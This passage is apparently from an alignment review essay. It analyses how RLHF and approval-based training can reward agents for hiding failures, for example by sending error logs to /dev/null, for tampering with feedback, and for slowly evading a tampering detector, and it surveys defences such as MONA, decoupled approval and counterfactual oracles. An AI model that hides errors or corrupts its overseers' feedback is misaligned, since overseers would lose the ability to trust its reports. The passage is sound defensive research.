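A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher $\overline{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that raters overestimate its results more and training rewards it more. An agent can meet this definition without intending or even representing the deception. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\overline{E}^-$ and a lower true value $J$ than the reference, meaning that raters underestimate its results less but the results are worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Reporting last week's work would take fifteen minutes, but the student spends the whole hour on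 it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem concerns a policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and a policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof starts from the fact that the two errors account for the whole gap between appearance and value:

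$$\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

Since $\pi$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worth less, the sum of the two differences is positive:

$$\big(J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big)+\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big)>0$$

Substituting the first equation, once for each policy, and rearranging gives

$$\big(\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\big)+\big(\overline{E}^-(\pi^*)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)\big)>0$$

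At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, $\pi$ has more overestimation and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, $\pi$ has less underestimation and a lower $J$, which is overjustification.

The theorem compares two policies, and an auditor who saw only one of them would learn much less. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action looks identical to a disastrous one, so the agent takes a mediocre action that the raters also underrate. In another case, the agent takes the best action and the raters overrate it.

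### The installation example

In Lang and colleagues' most detailed example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also send error messages to /dev/null, a Unix file that discards whatever is written to it. This is observation tampering, which means changing what the overseer sees of the outcome instead of changing the outcome itself. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ and leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. A rater who reads this log assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure.

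In one of the settings Lang and colleagues simulated, CUDA installs half the time, $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$. An attempt with normal logging is worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-4)=3.5$ on average, and one that hides errors is worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-5)=3$. But the rater scores a silent log at $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$ and so values the hiding policy at 4.5, and training selects it. They calculate that the agent logs honestly only if the rater's suspicion, $p_H$, exceeds $5/(5+r)$, here about 0.83. In their simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

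More suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers for a reward of 1. A rater with suspicion 0.9 scores the log from stopping at −4.4, while an openly logged attempt averages −2.5. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that whenever CUDA's chance of success is above zero and below a third, no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour, because the agent hides failures from trusting raters and makes pointless attempts for suspicious ones.

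In the second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics package worth another 5. By default the NumPy installer prints only errors. A verbose setting also reports success, which reduces the value by 1 because the user dislikes long logs. A failed installation also reduces the value by 1. If installation succeeds half the time, installing quietly is worth 3 on average, installing verbosely 2.5 and stopping after Python 1. If a rater who sees only Python in the log thinks there is a 0.9 chance that NumPy was installed quietly, the agent stops after Python and its work looks worth 5.5. If the rater thinks the chance is 0.1, the agent chooses the verbose setting. Stopping after Python also meets the definition of overjustification, because it removes a small underestimation and lowers the true value, even though the agent does nothing to justify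 itself. The two labels describe averages and don't always match their ordinary meaning.

Sometimes the rater has no good way to answer. In a roofing version of one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a cosmetic repair always leaves a clean ceiling. A sound repair usually does too, but occasionally it fails and the ceiling looks as if Arthur had done nothing. If Hugh prefers clean ceilings, Arthur makes the cosmetic repair. If Hugh prefers ceilings that look unrepaired, Arthur does nothing. No consistent preference between the two appearances makes the sound repair the single best choice.

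### Correcting for what the rater believes

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the work and how the environment behaves, and reasons perfectly from both. Such a rater would know that an empty log from the hiding policy always means failure, and would rate the policy at 0.5. Even a rater who saw nothing could work out the policy's average value. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and the policy also changes throughout training.

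A developer could instead leave the ratings as they are and correct for the beliefs behind them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which raters watched video of a simulated robot hand. The raters sometimes approved because they believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping and train the hand to grasp.

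For the NumPy example, Lang and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the true return up to a constant. The rater reads most of the logs correctly, and the values of those logs determine the value of stopping after Python. A failed NumPy installation has value 0 after Python and −1 without Python, and doing nothing has value 0, so stopping after Python must have value $0-(-1)+0=1$. If the rater gives the Python-only log a 0.1 chance of hiding a NumPy success and scores it at 1.5, the developer can solve $0.9\times1+0.1x=1.5$ to find that a quiet success has value 6.

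The CUDA example resists the same treatment. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two successes. If the rater thinks them equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings perfectly. So do −89 for a success with normal logging and 111 for a success with errors switched off, and an agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors. In general, another return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the ratings if and only if

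$$\tilde{G}=G+G'+c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ comes from some assignment of rewards to states and averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. More ratings of the same kind do not shrink it.

They tested the correction on artificial raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained in that setting. If there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. If ambiguity remains, some return functions that fit every rating lead to policies even worse than those that maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$.

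The correction requires the probability a rater gives to every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real person. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with a short list of features the rater cares about and how strongly the rater believes each is present. In their coding example, the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator judges four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the ratings contain no information about how bad one is, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity even though the evaluator still misses the first one. However, the developer must know that the evaluator missed the first one. Otherwise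 the two flawed pieces would seem to have the same features but different ratings.

Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need the evaluator's exact features. A richer set works if it leaves no ambiguity and can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's features allow. They propose drawing such a set from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* has also prompted work in other directions, such as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which treats evaluation on partial evidence as a game between an agent and a monitor.

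### When hiding information helps

An agent may also hide information for its user's benefit. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares its user's goals but has to learn what they are. In the paper, an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the user a more informative view. One view is more informative than a second if someone with the first could produce the second without knowing anything else about the world, for instance by blotting out part of a page.

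Even this assistant sometimes has to interfere, because it may know things the user doesn't. Suppose a user must choose between two versions of a program after reading a page of speed tests for each. The assistant knows that the second version corrupts files but cannot send a message, so it blanks that version's page. The user loses the speed figures but learns to avoid that version. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. A policy of blanking pages only for faulty versions gives the user information that showing every page would not.

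The assistant may also interfere in order to learn what the user wants. Hiding the prices in a catalogue, for example, would reveal which design the user likes. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the user plays optimally or can state their preferences.

The third reason is that some people make more mistakes when they have complete information. Suppose a user chooses between options A and B using the same noisy rule as Lang and colleagues' raters, with $\beta=1$. A is always worth 10, while B is worth 9 or 0 with equal probability. A user who knows B's value picks B 27% of the time when it is worth 9 and almost never when it is worth 0, which loses about 0.13 on average. A user who doesn't know B's value compares 10 with an expected 4.5, so they pick B 0.4% of the time and lose about 0.02 on average.

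Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy is less certain but can still form calibrated beliefs. In the empty-log case, by contrast, training pushes the agent towards high ratings instead of the user's goals, and the rater's figure of 0.7 doesn't come from knowing how this agent behaves. However, penalizing every gap in the record would also penalize the quiet NumPy installation, which was the best policy available.

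### Waiting for a fuller view

Hidden facts often come to light if the overseer waits, and the length of the wait can also be informative. Lang and colleagues describe two states that look the same to the rater. A short delay before the next informative observation makes one more likely than the other, while a longer delay leaves them equally likely. If the rater knows these probabilities and the developer models the rater's beliefs, the ratings determine the value of both states.

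Waiting would also help in the empty-log case. Suppose each undiscovered failure has a 10% chance per day of causing a visible crash, and the rater knows this. After 15 days, about 79% of the failures have caused a crash and earn 0. For the rest, 15 days without a crash raise the rater's confidence in an empty log from 0.7 to about 0.92. The hiding policy's rating is now about $0.5+0.5\times0.21\times0.92$, or just under 0.6, so the honest policy is rated higher.

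The calculation assumes that the agent does nothing during the 15 days. If it can intercept the crash reports, every failure stays hidden and earns 0.92, so the hiding policy's rating rises to about 0.96, compared with 0.85 if the rater had judged it on the first day. The longer the rater waits without seeing a crash report, the more confident they become that nothing failed, and after 30 days the rating would be about 0.99. Lang and colleagues leave out a more direct version of this problem, in which the agent itself tells people how things turned out. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. A longer wait protects the rater only if the agent can't interfere with how the crash reports or account statements reach them.

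## How outcome incentives return when the overseer learns from past results

Hugh could avoid rating a doctored record by rating every repair on the day Arthur proposes it and never revising the rating. No rating would then depend on how its own repair turned out. But Hugh bases his forecasts on the many ceilings he has already seen. If the last five ceilings Arthur coated stayed clean, Hugh expects the sixth to stay clean too, and he rates the coating accordingly.

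### Trusting what worked before

Christiano conceded that this is a problem while discussing an agent that defends a computer network and earns a reward whenever no attack seems to have happened. Such an agent could earn the reward by hiding attacks. His questioner suggested that the overseer give a low rating to any action whose rationale he can't follow. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that people probably rely on many regularities of this kind. An overseer who rejects all such actions ends up with a less capable agent. Better assistants might not solve this, because by the time the overseer understood one such action, the agent would have more sophisticated ones to propose.

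The questioner had assumed that Hugh approves an action only if he can foresee its good results himself. Christiano answered that an overseer sometimes expects good results because similar actions have turned out well before. He thought this reasoning was too important to leave out, and acknowledged that an overseer who uses it faces the same risks even without hindsight ratings.

The questioner then argued that the danger is not specific to approval-directed agents. In the example, someone protects her own network with an imperfect attack detector. She tries various changes, and one of them happens to make the detector report that all is well during an attack. She concludes that the change works and makes more like it, even though no agent has misled her. Christiano had said earlier that people who make sophisticated decisions for themselves understand why those decisions work, which is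 hard to reconcile with this example.

The example shows that a faulty record misleads anyone who learns from it. But Christiano had made exceptions for people who get lucky and for people who run very powerful searches, and training adds a powerful search. A training procedure can try millions of changes, compared with the dozen a network owner might try. Training may also teach the agent things that the overseer never learns from the same data. For example, Arthur may know that the coating only hides stains, while Hugh has only a list of clean ceilings.

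Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls this kind of gap a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. In its formal version, an overseer $B$ with utility function $U$ gives an agent $A$ the reward $B(y)$ for an output $y$. From $A$'s point of view, maximizing $B(y)$ is equivalent to maximizing $U(y)$ if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, meaning roughly that $A$ cannot predict which way the estimate is wrong. Hugh's estimate is not efficient relative to Arthur once Arthur knows about the rafters.

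### Counting the trials

The three-action example shows how quickly this can happen. Hugh starts with the same foresight ratings as before: 0.7 for the honest repair, 0.9 for the over-promising patch and 0.5 for the record-altering coating. Each time Arthur tries an action, Hugh moves his rating for it 10% of the way towards the recorded outcome. After $n$ trials the rating is

$$f_n=0.9^n f_0+(1-0.9^n)\,o$$

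where $f_0$ is the initial rating and $o$ the recorded outcome. The honest repair stays at 0.7, because its outcome matches the forecast.

| Times tried | Weight on outcomes, $1-0.9^n$ | Patch | Coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.830 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.767 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.710 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.659 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.613 | 0.705 |

The patch's rating falls below the honest repair's after four trials of the patch, and the coating's rating rises above the honest repair's after five trials of the coating. The formula is the same as for the mixed rating in the earlier example, with $1-0.9^n$ in place of $\lambda$, so learning from past outcomes is a slow form of hindsight. Here, though, each action has its own weight, which grows only when Arthur tries that action. The honest repair has the highest rating as long as Arthur has tried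 the patch at least four times and the coating at most four.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest rating, stays within those limits. Arthur fits the patch four times, Hugh stops trusting it, and Arthur makes honest repairs after that. The coating stays at 0.5 because nobody tries it.

Most training procedures also explore, sometimes taking an action that is not the top-rated one in order to learn from it. Suppose Arthur picks one of the three actions at random on a tenth of his jobs. He then tries the coating about once every thirty jobs and reaches the fifth trial after about 150. The coating is then his preferred action, and every further use raises its rating. If a hundred Arthurs share one Hugh and one set of forecasts, they reach the fifth trial after fewer than two jobs each.

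Greedy agents are also unsafe when outcomes are random. Suppose an honest repair scores 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, instead of always scoring 0.7. Four failures in a row lower its rating from 0.7 to 0.46. Arthur, who by then has also tried the patch a few more times, switches to the coating, which is rated 0.5. The coating produces a clean ceiling, so its rating rises and he never has a reason to switch back.

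Hugh may raise his rating of the coating without seeing it used, because he learns from similar actions and ordinary ceiling paint looks similar. If each clean ceiling after a paint job on a sound house moves that rating by 5% instead of 10%, ten paint jobs lift it just past 0.7 before Arthur has coated anything.

### A search without a planner

Arthur doesn't have to scheme for this to happen, so an overseer who examined Arthur's reasoning for signs of a plot would find nothing. Under myopic training, the result of today's coating has no effect on today's rating, so the theorem by Farquhar and colleagues still holds for each job, and Arthur has no control incentive on the ceiling. The result does change Hugh's next forecast, which affects the next job. The training process as a whole carries out the search by trying actions, recording results and favouring the actions with the best updated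 forecasts.

Myopic training still prevents Arthur from building up the coating's record on purpose. His first five coatings earn less than honest repairs would have. A myopic agent has no reason to accept that loss, but an agent that receives credit for ratings on later jobs does. Twelve coatings in a row earn a total of 8.41, while twelve honest repairs earn 8.40, so an agent that looks at least twelve jobs ahead does better by teaching Hugh to trust the coating.

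Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on the observed consequences of the agent's action, but they allow approval from learned reward models and prediction markets. If the rule covers only the action under review, a forecaster trained on the results of last year's coatings complies with it. A broader reading also excludes those results, though a forecaster gets much of its accuracy from such data.

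Some proposals deliberately include this kind of learning. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for a neural network that observes an agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs a reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish. Users could also report how satisfied they are, and developers could use those reports to adjust the network during learning. Such a network can learn that a popular exercise plan doesn't improve anyone's heart rate, but it can also learn to reward anything that raised the step count, such as strapping a phone to a dog, unless someone notices.

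### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo reached a related conclusion in his 2020 critique of myopic training by considering the overseer's forecasts. If an agent is rewarded for each berry it collects, it has reason to acquire resources and protect itself, because both lead to more berries. If an overseer instead approves each action according to how many berries the overseer expects it to produce, and those forecasts are accurate, the agent learns to do the same things. Ngo argued that training a competent agent requires an approval signal that reflects which actions lead to which results. He expected overseers to produce this signal by predicting outcomes and judging how good they are, in which case they could judge the actual outcomes instead.

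Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, defended myopic training. He agreed with Ngo that it need not produce an agent that thinks myopically, and that making a person do the forecasting is a serious handicap if that person could specify the right reward. But he argued that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, because most simple rewards favour gaining resources and control, but a small error in approval rarely has this effect. He cited an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of. Ngo replied that a supervisor watching closely enough to notice the circles could also have corrected the reward.

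Shah's argument is strongest when the approval standard stays fixed. Once Hugh is learning, a small error in the way he updates can grow into a large error in what he approves. Each update changes the coating's rating by at most 0.05, but together the updates move it from 0.5 towards 1.0, even though the repair is worthless.

Shah also doubted that people judge actions mainly by forecasting. He said that most of the time they follow habits and heuristics learned over the years. Most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he did not think they usually do so by predicting the results. Judging this way would protect Hugh if he believed that hiding damage from a homeowner is wrong, since fifty clean ceilings would not change his mind. A habit he formed by seeing what works would not protect him, because the ceilings would have shaped the habit too.

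Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that an approval-directed agent is unlikely to carry out a dangerous plan because many nearly independent judgements would all have to favour it. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, since the overseer asks the same question about every action. Learning from results makes them even less independent. After seeing five clean ceilings, Hugh thinks better of the coating, of similar coatings, and of any step that prepares for using one.

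Evan Hubinger proposed rewarding the agent for matching what the overseer would have done, so the overseer never has to rate the agent's actions or judge how effective they were. Arthur would no longer search for whatever Hugh rates highest, but would still copy Hugh's mistakes, including any Hugh had learned by trusting a faulty detector, as the network owner did.

Shah thought he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed with that description. Shah granted that an overseer training a more capable agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected overseers to remain more capable than their agents with help from other AI systems. In a debate between two agents, for example, the judge and one agent together oversee the other. Ngo had also mainly considered overseers more capable than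 their agents, and he thought the answer would depend on how that help works.

### What slows the return, and what it costs

The simplest way to delay the return of outcome incentives is for Hugh to learn more slowly. If he moves his ratings 1% of the way towards each result instead of 10%, the coating takes 51 trials to overtake the honest repair. But the patch then takes 34 trials to fall below the honest repair, so 34 families get a leaking roof in the meantime.

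Hugh could also require several forecasters to agree. One scheme for coping with mislabelled data splits the record into thirty parts, trains a separate forecaster on every possible choice of ten parts, and rejects any action that any forecaster objects to. Suppose a forecaster objects when it rates an action below the honest repair, and no part contains more than one coating trial. The coating then passes only after 25 trials instead of five, because every forecaster must have seen at least five of them. The scheme would take about thirty million forecasters, though a developer could use a random sample. It would only delay the coating, and would delay a good new repair just as much.

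Hubinger suggested something closer to an audit for a related problem, in which training stumbles on a flaw in the overseer. Developers would keep successive versions of a system, look for where the trouble began, and retrain from just before that point. Hugh could likewise trace the coating's 0.705 to five clean ceilings and find that nobody had looked at the rafters. This approach works only if the changes are gradual, as Hubinger expected, and someone recognizes the trouble, which he called a very open question.

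The strictest option is for Hugh to count a good result only if he understands why the action produced it. David Lindner described MONA's feedback in similar terms on the podcast AXRP (2025). Under this rule, the coating's rating stays at 0.5 however many ceilings it keeps clean. But the rule is hard to state precisely. Christiano pointed out that every action has some consequences we understand and many we don't, so "understood" has no obvious threshold. Hugh could ask Arthur to explain, but then Arthur can earn the rating with a persuasive explanation.

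Hugh can also lose value by rejecting methods he doesn't understand. Suppose Arthur offers him a range of methods that neither he nor his advisers can explain, all with spotless records. A fraction $q$ of them are sound and worth 1, like the unfamiliar membrane, and the others hide rot and are worth 0. Adopting one is worth $q$ on average, while the honest repair is worth 0.7. If $q$ is 0.9, insisting on understanding loses Hugh 0.2 per roof on average. If hidden rot eventually brings the roof down, and Hugh values that at −2, an unexplained method is worth $q-2(1-q)$ on average, which exceeds 0.7 only when $q$ is above 0.9. Hugh can't infer $q$ from the record, because both kinds of method leave the same clean ceilings.

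Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. MONA keeps the agent to strategies that human experts can understand, which they compare to the area lit by a spotlight. The agent therefore won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. In their view, whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm or benefit is at stake and how likely training is to find each kind of strategy. They judged the risks from the systems of early 2025 to be limited and did not recommend using MONA to train them.

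## Rating schemes between foresight and hindsight

MONA rules out every strategy its overseer can't understand. A designer can recover some of them by letting the rating depend a little more on results. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval $r^A$, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect observed reward to rise along the list, partly because the agent will find more reward hacks.

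Two autumn decisions show how the six schemes differ. Arthur can buy a thermal camera that would help him find the leak but that Hugh can't operate. He can also suggest, as before, that Hugh judge repairs from photographs, which would let Arthur send a picture of the neighbour's roof in spring.

### From Hugh's own forecast to a full replay

In the safest version, Hugh forecasts how he would finish the job himself after Arthur's step, and approves the step only if it would help him. The camera gets a poor rating because Hugh couldn't use it. The suggestion about photographs gets no special credit, since Hugh imagines photographing his own roof. Arthur can still oversell a step, but he gains nothing from preparing a trick that only he could complete. A major drawback is that Hugh must be able to carry out a whole plan before he can approve its beginning.

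Hugh can instead forecast how useful the step will be if Arthur carries on, without seeing what Arthur then does. People can often judge a plan they couldn't execute, so the camera now gets a good rating. The photographs still get a poor one, because Hugh doesn't see how they would help mend a roof. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. But it gives Arthur a new reason to exaggerate his own skill, since Hugh's forecast depends on it.

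If Hugh's forecasts are too weak, he can delegate them to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. Arthur can then earn approval for any plan the predictor understands, even if Hugh doesn't understand it. But the predictor may not serve Hugh's interests. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that summarizes loan applications and must leave out the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the agent has hidden the nationality in its wording, predict a high score for that reason, and never mention it. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. In Hugh's case, traders who know Arthur would foresee the picture of the neighbour's roof and bid up the suggestion about photographs. A market must also pay out on some recorded result, so its traders receive hindsight rewards even though Arthur receives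 his rating in advance.

The remaining three methods use outcomes directly. In one, Hugh finishes the job in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and rates Arthur's step by the result. This rules out any trick that Hugh is very unlikely to complete. He would never photograph the neighbour's roof, so on this point the method is safer than a market that forecasts how Arthur will finish, although it comes later on the list. But Hugh could complete a trick without realizing it. Arthur could leave a tin of stain-blocking paint labelled "sealant" by the ladder, and Hugh might well use it. In one MONA experiment, an agent learned to steer a frozen model towards a forbidden decision in much the same way.

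If Arthur finishes the job in the simulator, he is rewarded for the camera's full value, including any use nobody had thought of. The false photograph also earns reward, provided the simulated Hugh believes it. With a perfect simulator, Arthur's incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because Arthur gains nothing in training from real-world features it lacks. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, and note that a developer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The last scheme, a full replay in the real environment, recreates ordinary reinforcement learning exactly.

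A designer can also let real outcomes count for a limited number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that credits each action with the task rewards of the next $M$ steps, plus the overseer's approval of the situation reached at the end of them. This again rewards tricks that fit inside the window. Rewards beyond the window have no direct influence on the action, but they can have an indirect one, because training on them shapes how the agent behaves at later steps, and that behaviour affects the rewards inside the earlier action's window. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than optimizing the whole sequence.

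### Rating an action the agent did not take

In all of these schemes Hugh rates the step Arthur takes, so Arthur benefits if the step itself makes Hugh's judgement more favourable. In Christiano's essay, Hugh could already rate actions that Arthur never took. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built a training method on this idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and trains only on that rating.

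Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's honest approval of the queried action $k$ in situation $s$. The executed action leads to a new situation $s'$, which may corrupt the feedback by some amount $c_{s'}$, as when the agent presses a button that raises its score. The agent therefore receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. In ordinary approval training, the queried and executed actions are the same, so an action that produces a large $c_{s'}$ gets a high rating. In decoupled training they are independent, and the average update to the policy $\pi_\theta$ splits in two:

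$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that would make $k$ more likely. Its average over the policy's actions is zero because the probabilities must sum to one. So the second term vanishes, and the corruption adds noise to training but no bias.

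Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks apart. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, which the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
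| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Myopic training accounts for most of the reduction in tampering. Without decoupling, the myopic agents tampered only when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. Decoupling then removed roughly half to two thirds of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows what decoupling does when the overseer judges well. The figures are averages over only two training runs.

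Uesato and colleagues found that penalizing detected tampering did worse than no penalty. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before, then trained a new agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalized it whenever the detector fired. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes. It had learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

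In the three-action example, decoupling stops the coating from winning but not the patch. Suppose Hugh's usual foresight ratings are 0.7 for the honest repair, 0.9 for the patch and 0.5 for the coating, and that a spotless ceiling, which only the coating produces, makes him add 0.6 to whatever he rates next. Under ordinary approval training, the coating earns 1.1 and wins. Under decoupled training, the extra 0.6 goes to whichever action Hugh happens to be rating, so it favours none of them, and the patch wins with 0.9. Hugh gets a roof worth 0.2 instead of 0, but the false promise still works because it changes $\delta$ itself.

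The proof also requires that the corruption be the same for every queried action, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the feedback only for queries about itself. Suppose the spotless ceiling improves Hugh's opinion of the coating alone, from 0.5 to 1.0. If Arthur chooses the coating with probability $p$, a query about it follows an actual coating with the same probability, so its average rating is $0.5+0.5p$. That stays below the honest repair's 0.7 until $p$ reaches 0.4. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could survive if agents choose such actions rarely enough, and this example is consistent with that. But the feedback would not correct a policy that already favours the coating.

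Decoupling makes Hugh's job harder because he has to rate repairs that nobody carried out. He also can't simply add hindsight, because there is no repaired ceiling for him to inspect.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The false promise works because Hugh hears it before he rates. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this influence for systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles. In a small random share of cases, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer for accuracy. They call this an erasure. In all other cases the oracle's episode ends with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. The reward is

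$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, is one. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. The oracle earns nothing by persuading, frightening or flattering its readers, because it earns nothing whenever it has readers.

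Scoring an oracle only on unread predictions can make its published predictions inaccurate when they affect events. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Unread predictions had no effect on profits, but after a published prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. A forecaster scored on published predictions could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, but only by choosing the number that its own prediction would bring about.

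Hugh could ask such an oracle how each of the three repairs would turn out. In the erased cases someone must carry out the repairs, or there would be nothing to score, so a few houses get a leaking patch. The oracle learns only from these cases, and its scoring system must be safe from manipulation. If the score depends on the ceiling, accurate answers are 0.7 for the honest repair, 0.2 for the patch and 1.0 for the coating. Hugh will then choose the coating himself, because he asked the wrong question. But erasures are rare, so he can pay a roofer to open up the rafters in each erased case. The oracle's answer for the coating then falls to 0, and Hugh chooses the honest repair.

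Several later designs use the same idea with a different mechanism. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictor for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. If that assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer would fit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets a general condition called consequence-invariance, under which training may penalize a predictor for departing from what the data support, but never for what happened after people used its predictions.

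Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle whose answers people read and reward for real results, but it must choose from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. If Hugh kept the coating off the list, Arthur would choose the honest repair even under pure hindsight. The oracle must care only about its next reward, and designers must finish scoring one answer before asking for another. Otherwise, two answers that are harmless separately could combine into a dangerous message.

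### Showing part of the outcome or all of it

Hugh may also decide how much of a result to look at. Liang and colleagues built two versions of their hindsight method. The rater learns only some of what followed with partial hindsight, and everything relevant with full hindsight, which they call oracle hindsight.

In the study with human participants, people who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement, while people who bought nothing learned nothing more. This exposes a false claim that a television has 8K resolution. But if a chatbot falsely says that no set in the shop has 8K, a shopper who leaves without buying one never finds out. A shopper who bought a suitable set may also not learn that a cheaper one would have done. Under partial hindsight, these failures barely lower the chatbot's ratings, so training provides no strong incentive to correct them.

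Hugh also has only partial hindsight if he sees the ceiling but not the rafters, and full hindsight would expose the coating. Arthur would still have an outcome incentive, since he could gain by using methods Hugh would never have endorsed, but he couldn't gain by hiding the results. A full inspection of a real roof is slow and expensive, but in a simulation Hugh can look at the rafters whenever he likes, provided the simulator tracks them.

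### The dispute over simulated hindsight

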